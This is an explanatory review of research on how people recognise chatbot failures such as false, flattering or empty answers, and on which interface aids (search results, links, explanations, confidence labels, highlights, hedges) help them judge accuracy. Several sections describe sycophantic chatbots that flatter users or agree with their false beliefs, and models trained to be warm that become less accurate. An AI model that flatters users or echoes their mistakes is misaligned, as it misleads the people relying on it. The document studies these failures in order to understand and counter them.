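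Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between July and December 2025. Users checked for consistency, and said they also recognised sycophancy by stock praise such as "Perfect" and "Fantastic" and by approval of ideas they knew to be weak.

Some users' diagnoses are doubtful. One user had seen ChatGPT contradict itself about dentistry, medicine, cars and current events, and concluded that it was built to agree with people. That is possible, but answers can also vary by chance when the user's opinion stays the same. Another user, who had health anxiety, complained that ChatGPT agreed with everything, citing the figures about illnesses it gave when asked. Those figures may well have done harm, but ChatGPT can comply with a request for figures without endorsing a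 false or unwarranted opinion.

Noshin and colleagues found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy. Their sample therefore leaves out people who encountered sycophancy but called it something else, like the students in Bo and colleagues' study who blamed their own questions.

Other users don't diagnose the failure at all. *MonitrLLM* (2026) classified students' conversations with ChatGPT and needed a category for people who were plainly dissatisfied but whose transcripts and notes didn't reveal the fault.

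### What the questionnaires can separate

A good questionnaire might draw out distinctions that users don't make unprompted. Müller, Steiger and colleagues developed one for made-up facts in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). After using a chatbot, people rate ten statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statements come in pairs, one favourable and one unfavourable, on five topics: facts, sources, logic, deceptive presentation, and response to correction. The score for each topic is

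s = (p − n)/4,

where p is the rating of the favourable statement and n that of the unfavourable one. It runs from −1 to +1, and higher is better.

In late 2025, 193 people who didn't work in AI each tried two of five free chatbots. They asked questions they could check and trick questions about things that don't exist. Their marks differed by topic, averaging 0.34 for facts, 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for presentation. In 23% of the evaluations, people agreed that the chatbot had often made things up, and in 44% that it had presented false information in a confident and misleading way.

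The topics still overlapped, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.72. A chatbot that invents facts may also invent sources, or one bad answer may lower a user's opinion of everything. The study can't show which explanation is right because nobody checked whether the answers were true.

People were also least consistent when rating presentation. Someone who agrees that false information was easy to recognise should disagree that it was misleading. Ratings of these two statements were consistent in 61% of evaluations, compared with 74% for the pair on logic.

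Even a perfect score on all five topics wouldn't separate confabulation from sycophancy and emptiness, because none of the statements mentions flattery or a lack of information. One favourable statement is that the user could get more accurate answers by prompting for them, and a chatbot that gave in to every objection might do well on it. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot that seems responsive may only be accommodating the user. An empty answer could also score well on facts because it contains few factual claims.

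*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a 2025 review, found that none of the measures of flattery it examined tested how people perceive the behaviour. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures this perception in three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Models instructed to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three, so the scale does pick up differences between chatbots. But higher excitement scores went with more favourable views of the chatbot, and sycophancy overlapped with perceived empathy. Users may notice the enthusiasm and count it as a merit. Like the six statements Yu and Rau used for their five levels of flattery, the scale isn't designed to detect made-up facts or empty text.

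### Experts draw the lines differently too

To score readers' diagnoses, researchers need correct answers to compare them with, and experts disagree about what those answers are. Professional copy-editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop, and experts also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours they described by whether the chatbot defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission.

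The largest group, 44 papers, covered chatbots that openly agree with a user's factual or logical error. In these cases, "false" would also be a correct label for the chatbot's answer. Only one paper covered subtle deference to the user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for feedback.

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 described behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Deference to a user's position was rated about the same whether it was open (1.13) or subtle (1.20), but behaviour directed at the user as a person averaged 1.15 when open and 0.14 when subtle.

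These averages hide a great deal of disagreement. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, meaning that only about 18% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the behaviours. The rest came from differences between experts and from inconsistency. Yet the reliability of the average was 0.960. A standard formula connects the two:

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r],

where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. With r = 0.184 and k = 106, R is 0.96, so the high figure is what averaging over so many people produces. By the same formula, a panel would need about 18 experts to reach a reliability of 0.8. A lay reader marked against one expert's opinion could lose points for a perfectly defensible answer.

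The definitions also affect which chatbots look sycophantic. Ye and colleagues point out that the SycEval benchmark, which tests whether models give way on facts, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which measures behavior such as validation in personal advice, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic.

### When the failures arrive together

Users have even more trouble telling failures apart if the same chatbot tends to produce several of them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used a model to rewrite replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on factual and medical questions.

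On average, the warm models made errors 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London".

The training process alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Warm replies were also shorter, but the gap was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

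The 7.43-point gap appeared when users had stated no opinion for the model to echo, so flattery of that kind can't explain it, though a reader who gets a warm, wrong reply might reasonably blame flattery. If the warm models would have made those extra errors without a stated belief, the errors account for about two-thirds of the 11-point gap on questions with a false belief. This estimate is rough, because stating a belief can also change which wrong answer a model gives. A friendly tone can be a useful warning that something is wrong, but it can't reliably tell readers which failure they are looking at.

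### The missing experiment

An experiment that settled the matter would need answers with every combination of the three failures. Each failure is either present or absent, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of every answer. For someone who thinks that boiled eggs keep for a month, they might be:

| False | Flattering | Empty | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | "About a week." |
| Yes | No | No | "About three weeks." |
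| No | Yes | No | "About a week. You clearly know your way around a kitchen." |
| No | No | Yes | "It depends on a number of factors." |
| Yes | Yes | No | "About three weeks. You clearly know your way around a kitchen." |
| Yes | No | Yes | "It depends on the colour of the shell, among other factors." |
| No | Yes | Yes | "It depends on a number of factors. You clearly know your way around a kitchen." |
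| Yes | Yes | Yes | "It depends on the colour of the shell, among other factors. You clearly know your way around a kitchen." |

Open praise is the easiest kind of flattery to add without changing the facts. Agreement is harder to add, because agreeing with a mistaken user also makes the answer false. Researchers could vary agreement without adding a factual error by using questions of judgement, such as who was to blame in a quarrel.

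Half of the readers would be the people who had asked the question and given their opinion, and half would be outsiders reading the same exchange. If the outsiders recognised flattery more often, the difference would show how much harder flattery is to recognise when it is aimed at the reader.

Readers should first say in their own words whether anything is wrong, since a list of faults tells them what to look for. They could then tick as many faults as they thought applied, and should also be able to say that they would need to look something up. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) made a similar distinction in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, where crowdworkers marked errors in news-style text. One label was for facts the reader knew to be wrong, and another, "Needs Google", was for claims the reader couldn't judge without a search. The workers used "Needs Google" most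 often on text that people had written, so researchers shouldn't count such doubts as detected errors. The workers had passed a long training test, and untrained readers might use the labels less consistently.

For each label, the researchers could fit an equation such as

logit P("false") = β₀ + β₁F + β₂S + β₃E,

where F, S and E are 1 if the answer is false, flattering or empty, and 0 if not. If readers diagnose well, β₁ will be large and the other two effects close to zero. A positive β₃ would mean that emptiness makes people doubt the facts, much as irrelevance did for the crowdworkers in 2023. A negative β₂ would mean that praise makes them less likely to report an error. Extra terms for pairs of failures would show whether one fault hides another.

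Seven of the eight versions are faulty, which would soon make readers suspicious. Adding six more sound answers to each set of eight would reduce the share of faulty ones to half, and another group could see a much smaller share. Eight versions and two kinds of reader make 16 conditions. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% correct diagnoses, the study would need about 290 judgements per condition, or 4,640 in total. That would take 580 people judging eight versions each, and somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Several of the experiments on flattery alone were larger.

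## Do knowledge, experience or training make people better at it?

Lay readers might judge AI text better if they knew more about the subject, used chatbots more often, took a lesson in how chatbots fail, or found out each time whether an answer was right. Researchers have tested all four, mostly with false answers rather than flattering or empty ones.

### Subject knowledge

*MedHalu* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 people who had degrees in health or medicine with 30 who had no such background. Each person had two hours to judge 50 answers to health questions. For about three-quarters of the questions in the collection, the researchers had told GPT-3.5 to write an answer that stated a false fact, contradicted itself or strayed from the question. Three language models also judged the answers.

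The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a judge identifies faulty answers and how well they identify sound ones.

| | General health topics | Public's questions to a US medical library | Medication questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

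The paper's accuracy and recall figures also give rough hit rates (H) and false-alarm rates (F). With three-quarters of the answers faulty,

recall = ½[H + (1 − F)]

accuracy = ¾H + ¼(1 − F).

On general health topics, laypeople had a recall of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.67, which means they caught about 59% of the faulty answers (H) and rejected about 9% of the sound ones (F). By the same calculation, experts caught 78% and rejected 10%, so their d′ was about 2.1, compared with 1.6 for laypeople. Expertise helped much less with the questions that the public had sent to the medical library, which were longer and often unclear. On those, experts caught about 60% of the faulty answers but also rejected about 44% of the sound ones.

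Some of the experts' advantage may have come from looking things up, as they told the researchers that they had used trusted medical websites, including the NHS site, as well as their own knowledge. The labels are also open to question. Agarwal and colleagues report that experts agreed closely with the intended labels (κ = 0.83), but the experts' accuracy in the test was only 59% to 81%. Since κ can never exceed the raw share of agreement, the two figures can't come from the same judgements.

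The study breaks down scores by type of error only for the models, so we can't tell which errors laypeople missed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did best on answers that contradicted themselves, which a reader can spot without medical knowledge. They generally did worst on answers that strayed from the question. In one example, which is closer to empty fluency than to confabulation, somebody asks what damage hydrogen peroxide drops would do to a broken eardrum, and the reply is "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you."

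The comparison between people and models is probably out of date. The preprint *MedHalu* had reported the overall scores for experts and laypeople by September 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three models in that comparison. The gap between experts and laypeople doesn't depend on how well the models judged, but newer models may make subtler mistakes than the ones GPT-3.5 produced on request.

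### Familiarity with AI text

People who use chatbots a lot for writing can become very good at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of a series of magazine and news articles. In the first test, GPT-4o had written 30 of the 60 articles.

| | AI articles called AI | Human articles called AI | Approximate d′ |
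|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Five people who often did | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |

The four inexperienced readers were close to guessing, yet rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5. The five experienced readers then judged another 240 articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro and some that the researchers had disguised. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

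Nine people are too few to show how common this skill is. After one frequent user did almost perfectly, Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. They also worked with text, so editing skill may explain some of their success. The skill can also fail on a new model. One of the five caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of o1-pro's, because they took o1-pro's informal style as a sign of a human writer.

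Recognising AI text is a different skill from recognising false text. If 10% of AI articles and 2% of human ones contained a serious error, an article from an even mix would have a 6% chance of containing one. A reader who correctly identified the article as AI-written could raise that estimate to 10%. A chatbot user already knows that an AI wrote the answer, so they would start at 10%. Noticing a typical AI word such as "testament" would help them judge whether the answer is false only if the word were more common in false answers than in true ones.

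Most of the clues the experienced readers used have no obvious link to truth. The readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and grammar in 25%. Quotations, mentioned in 22%, may be an exception. The models had written the articles from little more than a headline, so a reader who thought a quotation sounded fake had probably noticed a made-up one. Russell and colleagues didn't investigate factual accuracy, because it didn't seem to be an important cue.

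Familiarity may help people more with spotting empty text. The experienced readers also complained about vague, optimistic conclusions, irrelevant detail and a lack of original ideas. But the study didn't assess whether the articles were informative, and human writers can be vague too.

General experience with chatbots also doesn't seem to protect people from chatbots' other faults. In Bo and colleagues' experiment with novice programmers, frequent users were no more likely than the rest to notice sycophancy. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than those who knew less.

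### Lessons about AI

A short lesson can make people more suspicious of AI answers without making them better at judging those answers. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school solved eight maths puzzles with GPT-4o's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of them spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction.

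| | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | Approximate d′ | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 49% | 37% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Brief introduction | 56% | 19% | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The difference in accepting wrong advice could easily be due to chance. With so few pupils, the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The increase in rejecting correct advice, however, was statistically significant. Taken at face value, the lesson made pupils object on weaker grounds (a lower criterion) but didn't make them better at telling wrong advice from correct advice (discrimination).

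The pupils often seem to have accepted or rejected advice without working out the puzzle. In one weighing puzzle, more than half accepted a solution that gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams. When pupils rejected wrong advice, they chose the right answer from the four remaining options 32% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often.

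Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance, though on simulated AI systems rather than chatbots. But *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a news item from the German research centre TRR 318, reports that telling people to be sceptical tended to make them perform worse when an AI misclassified images.

A longer lesson with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended each solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini.

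Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out important information, so they tended to produce generic or incomplete answers. Pupils who had attended the workshop used these poor prompts 52% of the time, compared with 67% for pupils who had not. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They also distinguished more sharply between answers to good and poor prompts when judging whether an answer was correct, and their final work was modestly better.

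This suggests that training can improve discrimination, at least for incomplete answers. But the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual pupils at random, and they left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. They also tested pupils only two days later. Clerc and colleagues note that the workshop didn't cover sycophancy or checking facts against other sources.

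Lessons can also make people more selective about what they ask AI, rather than more distrustful of it in general. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed Australian adults without a university education either an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both groups said they were less likely than a control group to ask it about riskier health problems, but their willingness to ask about minor ones didn't change. The trial measured people's intentions, not whether they could spot a bad answer.

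### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

People might also learn to distrust a chatbot by watching it fail. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with about 930 decision-makers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again.

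The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. Over the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, and agreed with the participant twice. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. The instructions warned that it might not always be correct, and some participants also saw the right answer after every conversation. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

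| Fifth question | Right answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One they were sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| One they were sure about and had right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, there was no reliable difference in persuasiveness between an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row and one that had been right four times. The last two rows come from one experiment that assigned feedback at random, so a difference between groups of students is unlikely to explain the result.

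In the same experiment, participants without feedback still resisted some of the adviser's errors. When it disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But resisting those errors didn't make them warier of the adviser on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

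Feedback taught people how far to trust the adviser, which isn't the same as spotting a wrong answer. After a perfect record, 67% gave up a correct answer that they had been sure of. That was a reasonable thing to do. Answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time. If an adviser that is right with probability r disagrees with such an answer, the odds that the participant is right are

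(0.55/0.45) × (1 − r)/r.

After four right answers out of four, a cautious estimate of r is 5/6, which comes from adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The participant then has about a 20% chance of being right and should switch. After four wrong answers, the estimate is 1/6 and the participant's chance of being right is 86%, so they should keep their answer. Most people with feedback did just that. A good record can therefore lead a sensible user to accept a reliable chatbot's occasional error.

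In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone saw the right answers. People agreed with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%. On the fifth question, people switched to GPT-5's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers were also much less convincing when they defended a false answer (33%) than a true one (65%). GPT-5's gap was smaller (63% for false answers and 78% for true ones), but the difference between the two gaps could also be due to chance.

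Knowing the subject gave little protection here. People who rated themselves as more expert answered more questions correctly at the start, but the adviser persuaded them just as often. This doesn't contradict the medical results, because few participants claimed advanced knowledge and they weren't supposed to look anything up. Participants were less likely to give up a correct answer when they were confident in it. Across the experiments, their estimated chance of switching was 82% if they were 50% confident and 60% if they were 90% confident.

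Feedback also didn't help people work out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the consistently wrong adviser knew that it was often wrong. But they rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) almost as highly as the true explanation, that somebody had told it to mislead them (5.9).

These advisers argued for assigned answers, whereas ordinary chatbots aren't usually designed to mislead. Each participant had only five short conversations, and nobody earned more for being right, though money might not have changed much. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong. Paying people for correct answers raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, while people without the AI scored 27%.

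### What everyday use leaves out

People in these experiments got immediate, clear feedback on every question, including those where they had followed the adviser. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback. As Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly ask about things they don't know. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application can have many causes. Some historical, personal and political questions never get a settled answer.

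People can also draw the wrong conclusion from experience. If a chatbot says a three-week-old boiled egg is safe to eat, someone who eats it and doesn't fall ill may decide that the chatbot was right. An empty answer makes no definite claim, so later events can't prove it wrong.

Users are also most likely to check the answers that already look doubtful. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers contain a minor error, and a user looks up only the ones that seem wrong. If they notice 25% of the errors, like the readers in *Fakes of Varying Shades* who saw no warning, they will confirm five and miss the other 15. They could easily conclude that the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time.

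## Which interface aids help users judge whether an answer is correct?

Users mostly check answers that already look doubtful, so designers have tried adding links, highlights and confidence scores beside answers to help people judge them. An aid helps only if it makes users better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, rather than just more or less suspicious of every answer.

A simple way to test whether an aid helps users judge accuracy is to have them rate answers and subtract the average rating of false answers from the average for correct ones. This gap widens if the aid helps users tell the two apart, but not if it lowers every rating by half a point and makes users seem more cautious.

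### Search results

Search results help users judge whether an answer is correct. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 Americans rate nine answers each: three sound, three with a minor error and three with a major one. The questions came from TruthfulQA, as in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, but GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the answers. One group had no aid. Another saw Google's top three results beside each answer. The third got a search bar with an editable query already typed in, and had to run the search themselves.

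| Mean accuracy rating (1 to 5) | No aid | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Gap between sound answers and minor errors | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Gap between sound answers and major errors | 0.97 | 1.34 | 1.53 |

Giving people search results nearly doubled the gap between their ratings of sound answers and of answers with minor errors. Their ratings of sound answers stayed the same, so they had not simply become more suspicious of every answer. People who searched for themselves rated false answers about the same as those who were given results, but rated sound answers higher. The general warning in *Fakes of Varying Shades* widened the gap by only 0.18 points for minor errors and 0.28 for major ones.

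A gap in ratings can also widen because people use more of the scale, even if they are no better at telling answers apart. Dividing each gap by the typical spread of the ratings adjusts for this. For minor errors, the result rises from 0.46 with no aid to 0.82 with supplied search results and 0.96 when people do their own searches. For major errors, it rises from 1.21 to 1.62 and 1.63. Both aids therefore seem to help people tell answers apart, but doing their own searches may add little beyond supplied results when the error is major.

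The searches worked well partly because about nine in ten of the results contained a correct answer. TruthfulQA's questions cover common misconceptions, which many web pages correct. A search about someone's own lease or symptoms might find nothing useful. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who found inaccurate results sometimes made worse decisions than if they hadn't searched. People in the third group also had no choice about searching, whereas ordinary users can skip it.

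People with search results rated the AI itself lower (3.34 out of 5 when the results were supplied, 3.33 when they searched) than people with no aid (3.55). All three groups had seen the same kinds of answers, so the search results probably exposed more of the errors. A developer who kept only the features that raised users' opinion of the chatbot would remove the search results.

### Links to sources

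Many chatbots give links instead of showing the evidence, so users have to open them to check an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both links and explanations. In August 2024, 308 Americans answered eight two-choice questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Theta's answers, half of which were wrong, came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate.

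Treating disagreement with Theta as an objection gives these approximate values for discrimination (d′) and criterion (c):

| Aid | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Without an aid, d′ is negative because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. The changes between rows therefore matter more than the values themselves. Links alone raised d′ by about 0.48 and barely changed the criterion.

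Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but left them closed. Even with a useful source open, people got most of these questions wrong. People also spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a link (2.11 minutes against 1.08). Since people chose whether to click, some of the difference in accuracy may reflect who they were rather than what they read.

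People may overestimate how much they check chatbot answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025, and 94.7% said they checked answers some of the time. The most common methods they reported included looking things up online and reviewing the chatbot's sources.

Links can make an answer look credible even if nobody opens them. When the AI system Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links made people less likely to agree with it but raised their confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

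Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans text from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references and links raised trust, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or were broken or made up. People shown links clicked more and spent longer on the results, but apparently not enough to discover the bad links. The experiment didn't compare true answers with false ones, so it doesn't show how links affected people's ability to spot errors in the text.

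*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports a similar result for questions that participants asked themselves. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, and some citations were picked at random from earlier queries. Citations raised trust even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, either because they found problems or because they were already suspicious.

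Links can therefore improve discrimination if they lead to good evidence and people read it. For everyone else, they mostly raise trust.

### Explanations

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. In the table above, c rises from 0.61 to 0.86, so people became less suspicious. The small rise in d′ could be due to chance. People also rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7).

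Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, 65.3% of people who saw no explanation wrote a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% of those who saw an explanation.

An earlier, smaller experiment by Si and colleagues, with 16 people in each group, found the same problem in fact-checking. As Kim and colleagues describe the experiment, explanations made people rely more on the model even when it was wrong, but contradictions within the explanations could reduce that reliance.

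Contradictions in explanations helped Theta's users too. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, more than two-thirds of South Americans were said to live in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, differences between questions may explain some of the gap.

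Explanations can still be worth having if the chatbot is usually right. Suppose it is right with probability p. Using the rates from Theta's users, the share who end up with the correct answer is

links only: 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p)

links and an explanation: 79.9p + 23.1(1 − p).

Links alone do better when fewer than about 57% of the chatbot's answers are correct, and links with an explanation do better above that. When 95% are correct, the figures are about 71% for links alone and 77% with an explanation. With a reliable chatbot, accepting more answers is better unless a missed error could do serious harm.

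Explaining how the AI works seems to do little. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's description of how its AI search works and what its limitations are. On average, the description had no effect on trust, but people with less education and people who had never used generative AI became more willing to share the answers.

### Confidence labels

Chatbots can also display a level of confidence in their answers. In the main experiment by Warren and colleagues, in June 2025, 5,151 American chatbot users each saw a screenshot of one question and answer about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Many screenshots also showed a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence in the answer. The researchers assigned these signs regardless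 of whether the answer was right.

People who saw one of these confidence labels rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and wrong ones 3.62. They also gave answers labeled high-confidence an average of 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The label had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, so it didn't help people tell them apart.

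Labels that matched the truth would widen the gap. If the two effects simply add together, the expected gap between right and wrong answers is about

0.15 + 0.15(s − f),

where s is the share of right answers with a high-confidence label and f is the share of wrong answers with one. Random labels make s and f equal, leaving the gap at 0.15. Perfect labels would double it to 0.30, which is still small. Users might respond more strongly once they had seen that the labels were reliable, but people in this experiment saw only one answer each.

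People also disagree about what a confidence score means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

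### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlights can show which part of an answer needs checking. An early tool, *HILL* (Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2024), asked ChatGPT to find errors in its own answers and marked them. In a survey, 17 people gave HILL 6.71 out of 7 for drawing attention to possible made-up facts, compared with 3.65 for ordinary ChatGPT. But the researchers didn't measure whether the highlights helped people reject wrong answers.

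In a test of 128 questions, HILL flagged 24 of the 38 wrong answers (63%) and 28 of the 90 right ones (31%), which gives a d′ of about 0.83. By the formula for confidence labels, flags this accurate would widen the gap in ratings only from 0.15 to about 0.20.

False alarms would become a bigger problem for HILL as chatbots improved, as they would for unaided readers. If only 5% of answers were wrong and HILL still flagged right and wrong answers at its current rates, about nine in ten of its flags would be on correct answers.

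Users may instead trust an answer too much when it has no highlight. HILL flagged no errors in 76 of the 128 answers, but 14 of those 76 were wrong. Survey participants were less critical of statements presented as facts in HILL than in ChatGPT. Leiser and colleagues warn that this could increase over-reliance when the tool misses an error.

Tests with readers have had mixed results. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Do and colleagues that used highlights to show how factual each part of an answer was. The highlights made answers easier to check and raised readers' trust. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers. People in that study may have become more doubtful of answers in general without getting better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

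In Li and Aral's much larger experiment, marking uncertain passages in orange lowered people's trust in the answers. Also marking passages the AI was confident about in green made the drop smaller. People who saw highlights clicked less and spent less time on the results, so the marks seem to have discouraged them from using the answer rather than prompted them to check it. The experiment didn't compare right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether this caution was useful.

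### Hedged wording

A chatbot can also say in its answer that it is unsure. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an experiment with 404 people. According to a summary of the paper, expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance and made people's answers to medical questions more accurate. First-person phrases worked particularly well.

A newer experiment shows that the placement of hedges matters a lot. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person told an AI, GPT-4.1, which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. The person could see the target pattern but not the pieces, and so had to rely on the AI's messages. 210 people in the UK then read these exchanges and decided whether to accept each move or step in.

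The researchers changed the messages but not the moves. Some participants saw the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction. Others also saw a precise description of the chosen piece. Two further groups saw the description with hedges on some moves. For one group, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they hedged moves where the AI's own estimates showed high uncertainty about which piece the person meant.

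| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |
| Added description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |

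People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Adding only about five words to describe the piece helped considerably, because people could compare the description with the instruction. Accurate hedges helped even more and let people do about as well as those who could see the board.

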